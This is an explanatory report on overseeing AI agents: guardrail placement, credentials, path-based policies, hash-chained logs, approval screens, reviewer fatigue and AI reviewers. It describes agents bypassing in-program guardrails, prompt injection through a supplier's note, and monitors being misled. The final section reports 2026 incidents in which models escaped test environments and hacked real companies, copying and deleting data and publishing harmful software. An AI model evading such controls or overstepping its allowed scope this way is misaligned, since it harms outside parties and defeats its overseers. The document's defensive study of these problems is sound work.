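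Putting the check outside the model may not be enough if the agent can run code. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that such an agent could write code to bypass a guardrail inside the agent's own program. The company then also needs a sandbox, or has to prevent the agent from running code.

The best position for the check is a compromise. Software close to the model knows what task the agent is working on but is easier to bypass. Software close to the mail server or the bank is hard to avoid, but it may see only a valid credential and a plausible request. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, applied the same rules at four positions, using Oathpost, a control system that Shaw built:

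| Position | What it can see | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper inside the agent's program | All the arguments, but no network destination | 39.5 ms |
| Hook in a coding agent | The tool name and input that the coding agent reports | 43.9 ms |
| Proxy on the network | The destination and the main fields of the request | 54.7 ms |
| Gateway in front of the tools | The tool name and arguments | 91.8 ms |

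The times come from one laptop. The other positions' decisions matched the wrapper's in all 1,865 comparisons on test cases they could handle. The tests also exposed a defect in the coding-agent hook, which failed to consult the decision point for certain unusual inputs. Depending on the settings, the hook then either refused the call without recording a decision or did not stop it. Reviewing the rules would not have revealed the problem, because the rules were correct.

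### Credentials the agent can't misuse for long

If the agent has the mailbox password, it can send the email without going through the enforcement point. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) therefore gives the credentials for making changes only to the component that carries out approved actions, so the agent can propose an email but cannot send it itself.

Where an agent does need credentials, Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping them narrow, short-lived and revocable:

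- A narrow credential limits what a mistaken or manipulated agent can do. Common permissions are often too broad, since a permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the task.
- A short-lived credential soon becomes useless to a thief. An ordinary access key works for anyone who has it, and the mail server can't tell the agent from someone who stole the key.
- A revocable credential lets the company withdraw access when the user cancels a task, the model changes or the agent starts behaving oddly.

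An expiry time alone is a crude limit, because a one-hour credential still works for 50 minutes after the agent finishes a ten-minute task. Surapani and colleagues would limit authority by task as well as by time, and issue it only when a particular action needs it. The agent would have one credential that proves its identity and receive another for the action after the check. They also want a new review when an agent gains a tool, because an agent approved to read a calendar becomes much riskier if someone later connects it to payments.

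### Two permitted steps, one forbidden path

Suppose the agent also follows up on unpaid bills, so it is allowed to read customers' payment records and send emails. It reads the records of 200 customers and then emails a summary to a supplier. A rule applied to each action separately allows both, even though together they disclose customer data to an outsider.

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy that can catch this:

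πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent, with its registered purpose, owner and risk class.
- Pᵢ is the path so far, meaning every step the agent has completed in this task.
- s* is the action it now proposes, including the input.
- Σ is the state of the organisation, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

The result is the probability that the action would violate policy j. The same inputs must give the same result, so that an auditor can recalculate it later. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. Instructions in a prompt aren't a policy in this sense, because they influence what the agent proposes without evaluating the proposal.

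One of their example policies scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read, divided by the top of the sensitivity scale. If payment records rate 8 out of 10, the two steps look like this:

| Proposed action | Rule for single actions | Path-based score | Highest sensitivity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 200 payment records | Allowed | 0 | 8 |
| Email a summary to a supplier | Allowed | 8/10 = 0.8 | 8 |

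If the company holds every action that scores above 0.5, a person must review the email before the agent sends it. If the agent had emailed the supplier before opening the records, both steps would have scored zero.

Human approval then becomes another step in the path. Kaptein and colleagues describe a separate policy that requires approval before high-risk agents take external actions. That policy's score drops from 1 to 0 once the path contains an approval. But the data policy above considers only what the agent has read, so it would still return 0.8 and the email would still not be sent. A company has to write the data policy so that a matching approval lowers that score too.

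Several policies can apply to one action. Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into the probability that the action violates at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, enough to hold an action that no single policy would have held. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it counts a feature of an email twice if two policies react to it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend logging a new policy's scores for a while before letting it block anything.

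The scores aren't yet real probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Kyvvu, the company behind their reference implementation, uses the scores as measures of severity, and two of them are affiliated with it. Calibrating the scores so that 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation would require many past cases that people had labelled as violations or not.

A policy based on sensitivity also restricts harmless actions. After reading payment records, the agent needs approval even to email a supplier its opening hours. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes more precise systems that check where the values in a call came from. These should let the opening hours through, but they may miss information the agent has inferred. *If Agents Were Angels* likewise concludes that inference from permitted observations needs a separate defence.

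The agent might also ask another agent to send the email. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that delegation can't remove an approval requirement under two rules. The first is that a call needs approval if any agent in the chain would need it, and the second is that the chain may use only tools allowed to every agent in it. If one agent may read records and send emails, and the next may send emails and make payments, together they may only send emails. The proof covers only calls that go through the checking procedure, so it doesn't help if the second agent has its own way to reach the mail server.

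### Which actions go to a person

Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the check to the risk of the action:

| Risk | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading | The agent uses a narrow credential, and the system logs the call |
| Medium | Other operations of moderate risk, such as correcting a supplier's phone number | The server or gateway checks the authority of both the agent and the user |
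| High | Payments, deletions, software deployments, external messages, permission changes | The owner approves again, at the time of the action |

The phone number is only an illustration of a medium-risk action, since the paper doesn't list any. Renewed approval matters for high-risk actions because the owner's original request may have been vague. For example, a manager who asked the agent to "sort out the supplier" didn't necessarily agree to a payment.

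These tiers would catch the email with customer data, but only by holding every external email. Suppose the agent sends 300 external emails a day and has read sensitive records before sending 12 of them. A person would have to review all 300 under the tiers, but only those 12 under the path-based policy. The path-based policy would miss the email accepting the €18,000 offer, though, if the agent hadn't read anything sensitive. A company that wants fewer approvals therefore needs a second trigger, such as any email to a supplier with an open offer.

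Surapani and colleagues criticise approval screens that ask only "Allow this action?" because such screens don't show the approver what authority she is lending the agent. They want the screen to show the exact operation, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request. It should also let her approve the request once, edit it, narrow the agent's authority or refuse.

### Turning a log into proof

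An approval proves little unless the record ties it to one exact request, as dynamic linking does for bank payments. *LEANGUARD* likewise ties a user's confirmation to one exact tool call by an agent, and also to the state of the relevant company data when the user confirms. The confirmation works only once, and the agent has to ask again if that data has since changed, for example because someone edited a supplier's bank details.

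The next problem is that somebody may alter the log. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing a single character produces a different code. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If someone changes €18,000 to €8,000 in entry 40, that entry's hash no longer matches the one used to compute the hash of entry 41.

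Someone who controls the entire log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, so the chain isn't enough on its own. Digital signatures help because a forger would also need the recorder's private key. The company can also regularly give the latest hash to an independent party, whose copy would no longer match if the company rewrote earlier entries.

#### Missing entries

A hash chain that has lost its newest entries still passes verification, because the remaining links are intact. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a remedy on Oathpost in which the decision point saves each decision before returning it, and returns no decision if the save fails.

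Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached a client was in the record. A deliberately weakened version could answer before the database had written the decision to disk. Crashes lost seven of that version's decisions over five runs, but every chain from those runs still passed verification.

The record was less reliable as a list of what had happened. It contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer and another 4,548 that reached the client after its two-second deadline. An entry marked "allowed" doesn't prove that the email went out, so the system also has to record the result.

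A company must also choose what happens when the decision point is unavailable. By default, Oathpost lets the call run and records a gap. Kaptein and colleagues consider refusal the only acceptable default where regulation requires the control, and they are right. Oathpost's default removes the check whenever the service fails, which leaves the agent unsupervised during the failure.

The speed is limited by the need to save each decision first. One customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second, which would be enough for 1,000 agents that each make a call every 20 seconds. Shaw ran these tests on one laptop too, so the figure is a poor guide to speed on a large server.

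#### *Proof of Execution*

Rhodes and Kang combine most of these protections. A contract specifies what the agent may do and for how long. A gateway decides on each action, an effector carries it out, and a separate recorder signs and stores the entries. The effector must receive the recorder's confirmation before it changes anything.

The system also saves the inputs that affected each step, such as a web page or a tool's response, so that an auditor can replay the run from them even if the live page has changed. The replay can show how the agent arrived at its email, as long as the system saved every input that mattered.

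Rhodes and Kang, who work at the software company AlphaBitCore, measured the extra time on a prototype running on a single desktop computer. Each figure is the average of 1,000 trials.

| Workload | Without the system | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Sequence of five steps | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| 50 actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

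The delay is about 2.7 milliseconds in each case, which hardly matters for an agent whose model takes seconds to respond. Storage may be a bigger problem. The record of a typical run takes about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, but the saved inputs can take 10 to 100 times as much.

To test detection, Rhodes and Kang bypassed the gateway and replaced, reordered and deleted entries, running 10,000 trials of each type of attack. The validator rejected every manipulated record and accepted every untouched one. As Rhodes and Kang acknowledge, the design guarantees these rejections, which makes the result less impressive. The tests didn't include an attacker with a stolen signing key. If an action leaves no entry, the validator may have nothing to reject, so the guarantee still depends on keeping the effector's credentials away from the agent.

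#### A perfect record of a bad approval

Suppose the head of accounts approves the email, but the company doesn't need the equipment. The record can prove that someone used her key to approve that exact text at 14:02, but not that the purchase made sense. Rhodes and Kang state that if the contract permits a harmful action, the system will certify it as valid.

The record can't prove that she understood the email either. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a person's key signed a request from proof that the person intended its consequences, and conclude that more cryptography can't prove intent. The gap between the two is wider if she approved only a general goal and the agent chose the supplier, price and wording. It narrows if she is shown the final email and reads it.

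Better records also create a privacy problem. A log detailed enough to show how customer data was disclosed may itself contain that data. Kaptein and colleagues suggest making the decisions widely available to auditors but restricting access to the contents. The log also tracks the people who approve requests. *If Agents Were Angels* advises companies to tell workers about such records and not to use them in employment decisions. IMDA and the FSB suggest using approval logs to identify careless reviewers, which conflicts with that advice unless the company responds with training or a lighter workload rather than discipline.

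### What agent protocols require on consent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open specification for connecting AI models to outside tools. Its current version dates from 28 July 2026. In specifications of this kind, a capitalised MUST is binding on anyone who claims to follow the text, while SHOULD is a strong recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses both:

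| Provision | Strength |
|---|---|
| A human in the loop can deny tool calls | SHOULD |
| The application asks the user to confirm sensitive operations | SHOULD |
| The application shows the user a tool's inputs before the call | SHOULD |
| The application logs tool use for audit | SHOULD |
| The server validates inputs, controls access and limits the rate of calls | MUST |
| The application distrusts a tool's description of its own behaviour, unless the server is trusted | MUST |

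The protocol's binding provisions are technical, and its provisions on user consent are all recommendations. It doesn't mandate any particular way of involving the user, so an application that never asks for confirmation can still comply.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview page uses stricter wording, stating that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" isn't formally binding, because it is in lower case and the page gives such words their special binding meaning only in capitals. The page also states that the protocol can't enforce its consent principles. An application without a confirmation prompt works with other companies' tools just as well as one with it, so the usual commercial penalty for ignoring a technical specification doesn't apply.

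The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), used a capitalised MUST to require certain intermediary servers to obtain consent for each client, meaning each application that connects through them. A user who approves an application once has not approved each call it may later make.

The July version makes approval during a call easier to build. Previously, a tool's server could ask the user for a confirmation or a missing detail only over a connection that stayed open. The new version removes that requirement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server still decides whether and when to ask, so a company that wants approval for every €18,000 commitment can't rely on each tool supplier to ask for it.

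Some products fill the gap with their own controls. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for MCP tools, says its gateway holds any call that matches a customer's approval policy. It also warns customers not to base important policies on a server's description of itself, since the server might label a deletion tool as harmless. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a platform for running agents, checks every call against the permissions of the agent's role. But according to Surapani and colleagues, the platform doesn't carry the identity of the person the agent is acting for, so the check can't consider that person's authority.

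A setting that makes an agent wait for human approval also needs testing. Agno's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (January 2026) announced that the confirmation settings in its agent software "now correctly" applied to MCP tools. A customer who had turned on confirmation before then may have assumed that a person was approving those calls. The customer could have checked in a few minutes by having the agent propose a harmless test email and seeing whether it waited for approval.

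## Approval prompts in use: how well human reviewers perform

A harmless test email shows whether an agent waits for a person's approval, but not whether that person would notice a harmful email. The best evidence on this is discouraging, and it comes from coding agents, whose users answer far more approval prompts than an accounts clerk would. In the largest experiment, people approved about six out of seven dangerous commands.

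### What users do with the prompts

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

Most of the commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, though many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a concern about safety.

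Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had one allowing any script in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and people's files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

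#### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

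Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, is consistent with that interpretation. It finds that developers who watch and interrupt review approval requests less closely. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

The interruptions are limited evidence of oversight. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't show how many.

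These figures come from one company's product, used mostly for programming, in late 2025 and early 2026. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped after ten.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its service for outside developers. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, which the company regards as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when they did not. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where there are probably more problems for a person to catch.

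### One dangerous command among many routine ones

For its August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

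The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | AI check blocked it | AI check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having a person review commands after the AI check would therefore have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the AI check also caught, but only 5% of those it missed, where the company most needed a second opinion.

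Fatigue explains part of the poor result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even 17% is very low, so shorter sessions alone would not fix the problem.

Anthropic sells the AI check that did so well here, and the testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs. A developer working on her own company's customer database would presumably read more carefully, but the 13.6% figure would have to improve a great deal to be acceptable.

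#### When people expect trouble

Reviewers did better in an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer can detect the problem only from the file's history.

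Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
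| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing reviewers more information considerably reduced unsafe approvals, but they took longer and refused a few more harmless requests. It is less certain that rearranging the same facts helped, because the estimated difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

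Half the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious. A clerk who sees one bad payment a month has much less reason, so these rates are probably better than a company should expect.

#### People without a software background

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per decision.

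A second group had an AI reviewer that handled some actions itself and referred the rest to the participants. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and the participants still approved 46% of them. Referring the right actions to a person therefore doesn't guarantee that the person will stop them.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. They approved more of these actions than participants who decided on every action, but the comparison is less reliable because everyone recruited later was put in this group.

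Not all these approvals were mistakes. Among those who decided on each action themselves, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical experiments isolate automation bias more clearly because researchers can compare how the same doctors perform with good and bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

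| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a manager who looked only at those cases could not tell which reviewers to rely on.

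Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 40 clinicians diagnosing a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. They used a randomised crossover design, in which participants work under each condition in random order and serve as their own comparison. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI help.

That figure is a share of errors, not of diagnoses, and it doesn't show that the AI did harm overall. Suppose the clinicians would make 100 errors alone and 44 with AI help, including 20 from following bad advice. Bias would then cause 45.5% of the remaining errors, but patients would still be much better off with the AI.

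AI is now about as accurate as radiologists at reading these scans, according to *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists* (de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues, 2026), which combined the results of earlier studies of the same injury. A doctor who defers to such a system will usually be right, which makes it harder to stay alert for the cases where the system is wrong.

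### Five hours of review, or seventeen minutes

Careful review also takes time. The daily load is

hours = tool calls × share held × seconds per review ÷ 3,600.

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 tool calls a day and the approval gate holds 5% of them for review. At three minutes each, the 100 reviews take five hours, which is most of one person's working day. If the gate holds 20%, the 400 reviews take 20 hours, and the company needs at least two and a half full-time reviewers.

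At ten seconds each, the same 400 reviews take 67 minutes, and one person could fit them in before lunch.

The table also includes Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible. The 7.2% figure comes from an illustration of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The 33 seconds is the median time with Hossain and colleagues' best screen.

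| Share held | Reviews a day | At 3 minutes | At 33 seconds | At 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 16 | 48 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5% | 100 | 5 hours | 55 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 7.2% | 144 | 7 hours 12 minutes | 1 hour 19 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 400 | 20 hours | 3 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |

Ten seconds is realistic, since Yan's participants took about eight. Three minutes may be more than a password reset needs, but it is little time to compare an €18,000 invoice with the contract.

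The number of reviews also affects their quality. In Anthropic's experiment, people performed worst after 50 prompts. A reviewer with 100 prompts a day passes that point halfway through the work, and one with 400 after an eighth of it. Breaks may restore some attention, but the experiment didn't measure that.

### Does the job make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", a problem they consider more fundamental than reviewer fatigue.

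Their argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, so the operator is least prepared for the rare emergency that the machine can't handle. An accounts clerk who has spent two years approving an agent's payments may no longer remember how to spot a forged invoice, and a new clerk may never learn.

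Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could arise even if no developer intended it. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training can reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next round of review worse.

The evidence for lasting skill loss among people who approve agents' actions is thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of AI use more generally, developers' own accounts of losing attention, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is fatigue within a session, which may pass after a night's sleep. To show skill loss, researchers would have to test the same reviewers, when rested, over many months. Lasting skill loss is plausible, though, and a company that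 waits for conclusive proof may by then have no staff who can still do the work.

Many of the proposed remedies are inexpensive:

- Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it can't anchor them.
- The screen asks a question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption the approval depends on.
- The agent groups related actions for review together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement.
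- Staff take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- The reviewer is competent in the task, doesn't benefit from the approval and has no target for the number of approvals.

Some of these measures have drawbacks. A reviewer who records a decision first has to examine the invoice from scratch, and only the three-minute reviews in the table leave time for that, not the ten-second ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, which gives software companies a commercial reason to leave such features out.

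### The case for fewer and better prompts

The opposing view is that people review badly because products ask them the wrong questions too often. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the 13.6% figure supports its claim about approvals. There is less support for focusing on monitoring and intervention, because nobody has shown that watching an agent works much better than approving its actions.

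Selective gates can give reviewers enough time to consider each action. If a company holds only irreversible actions for approval and they really are 0.8% of the total, one person can spend three minutes on each and finish in under an hour. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products with other designs, in which the user approves a whole plan, attaches comments to an approval, or is consulted only when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. The confidence threshold is a weak safeguard because the agent won't ask for approval when it is confident but wrong.

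Hossain and colleagues found that better screens also help, but not when a violation depended on a link across several earlier steps. People approved 7 out of 30 such requests whether they used the better screen or a plain log.

#### Letting another AI review first

OpenAI has gone furthest in published detail. Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues show what happens to 10,000 actions when a separate AI reviewer makes those decisions:

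1. 9,280 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval.
2. The AI reviewer examines the other 720 and approves 713.
3. It refuses seven. In four of these cases Codex finds a safer way to continue.
4. The other three reach the user.

For the company with 2,000 tool calls a day, 144 interruptions would become roughly three a week. But people would see only some of the actions the AI reviewer refuses and none that it approves, so its mistakes matter a great deal. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, and 99.3% of attempts to hijack the agent in order to run code or steal data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled it and it isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

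Anthropic's AI check performed worse on real cases. In the company's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

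That kind of mistake suggests a sensible way to divide the work. AI seems better at noticing a dangerous command, but the person who gave the instruction knows what she meant. A prompt that asks "Did you want to erase the old versions?" uses that knowledge, whereas a bare technical command is mostly tedious for her to review.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the AI check is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting hijacking. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a tool that secretly steals data. Each step looks like ordinary setup work, so the attack may fool both a person and an AI reviewer.

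Software that tracks data can catch some of these cases without judging how a request looks. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new one, and blocks actions that break the user's instruction. In tests with two small AI models, it cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120 on one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 on the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

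Anthropic made its AI check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Those people will now get much less practice, which is the situation Bainbridge described. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are part of the solution, so the disagreement is over whether someone who sees three requests a week will still judge them well.

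### Testing the reviewer

A company can find out how well its reviewers perform by testing them. The European draft standard on oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, but most organisations will find a checklist easier. With a checklist, an auditor can confirm that the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have met all three conditions and still approved the dangerous command. Bauer calls such procedures a poor proxy for the reviewer's ability, because an auditor can see the procedures but not the ability.

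*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes an alternative to checklists, in which reviewers work for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override bad outputs correctly. It also warns that this takes money and expertise in psychology, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the test. One compromise is to start with a checklist and run an experiment only if the answers leave doubt. That would be reasonable for low-risk systems, but a checklist can raise no doubts even when the reviewer is missing almost every error.

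More recent work makes the experiment cheaper, because a company can run it during normal operations. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, among the agent's proposals. For the invoice agent, a good test would work like this:

1. Prepare realistic errors, such as a changed account number, a duplicate invoice or a misread total.
2. Alter only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did, so that an approval can't move any money.
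3. Plant about one error a day at varying times, including late in the shift. If half the requests are bad, reviewers will be unusually alert.
4. Count the good payments that the reviewer refuses. Someone who refuses everything would catch every planted error.
5. Give the reviewer some comparable cases without the agent's recommendation. If she spots a misread total there but misses it when the agent vouches for it, the cause is automation bias. If she misses both, she needs training.

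A test with planted errors can expose a bad reviewer in a few cases, but confirming a good one takes more. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 90% would have just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 planted errors in a row. Catching all 29, which takes about six working weeks at one a day, therefore gives 95% confidence that the reviewer's rate is above 90%. With one miss, the same confidence requires 46 cases in total.

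Companies can also monitor reviewers using data they already have. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same, fewer disagreements over time, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, since disagreements will also fall if the agent improves. Planted errors can show whether the agent has improved or reviewers have become less careful. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work to satisfy it.

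The company then has to decide what catch rate is good enough. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum rate, so the company can start from the potential loss. If an agent proposes ten mistaken payments a year of €18,000 each, a reviewer who catches 90% of them leaves an expected annual loss of €18,000, compared with about €155,000 for one who performs like Anthropic's testers.

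## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test reached real systems

Planted errors can test a reviewer only if someone reviews the agent's actions. In several incidents in 2026, AI companies' agents broke into outsiders' computers during tests, and no person saw the actions before they took effect. Anthropic's tests measured how well its models can hack, so the company had left out its usual cybersecurity safeguards and relied on the test environment being sealed.

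### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the models then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the break-ins took place over five days and that the agent was apparently looking for the answers to its test. According to PBS, OpenAI called the episode a "significant security incident".

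The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the search and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and found three cases the next day. A fourth case, from January, came to light in August. In each case, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did.

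| Model | What it did | Did it stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | It had tried to abort the task but couldn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software in a public repository, from which 15 real systems installed it | No, it kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
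| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

### The boundary

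OpenAI's agent found a way through the boundary of its test environment. Anthropic's test environment was open from the start because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the opening until Anthropic's review.

A simple test would probably have exposed Anthropic's problem. Before each exercise, an engineer can have the machine try to contact a harmless outside address, and cancel the exercise if the address responds. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating all the internet access paths would have helped. The same test would not have protected OpenAI, because nobody knew about the flaw its agent exploited. A company therefore needs a second safeguard for when the boundary fails.

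The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one of its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The test required internet access, so only a check on the agent's actions could have prevented the unauthorised ones.

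### The check before the action

Anthropic's instructions did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. The company now thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. An enforcement point outside the model could have applied the same limit more reliably. It would have allowed connections only to the addresses of the exercise's machines, regardless of what Claude inferred about its surroundings.

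It would have been practical to require human approval for a few unusual actions, but not for every step, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. Before Mythos 5 published its software, it tried to obtain money for a phone number, found an email provider and registered an account with the repository. None of these steps belonged in a sealed exercise, and any of them could have triggered a request for approval.

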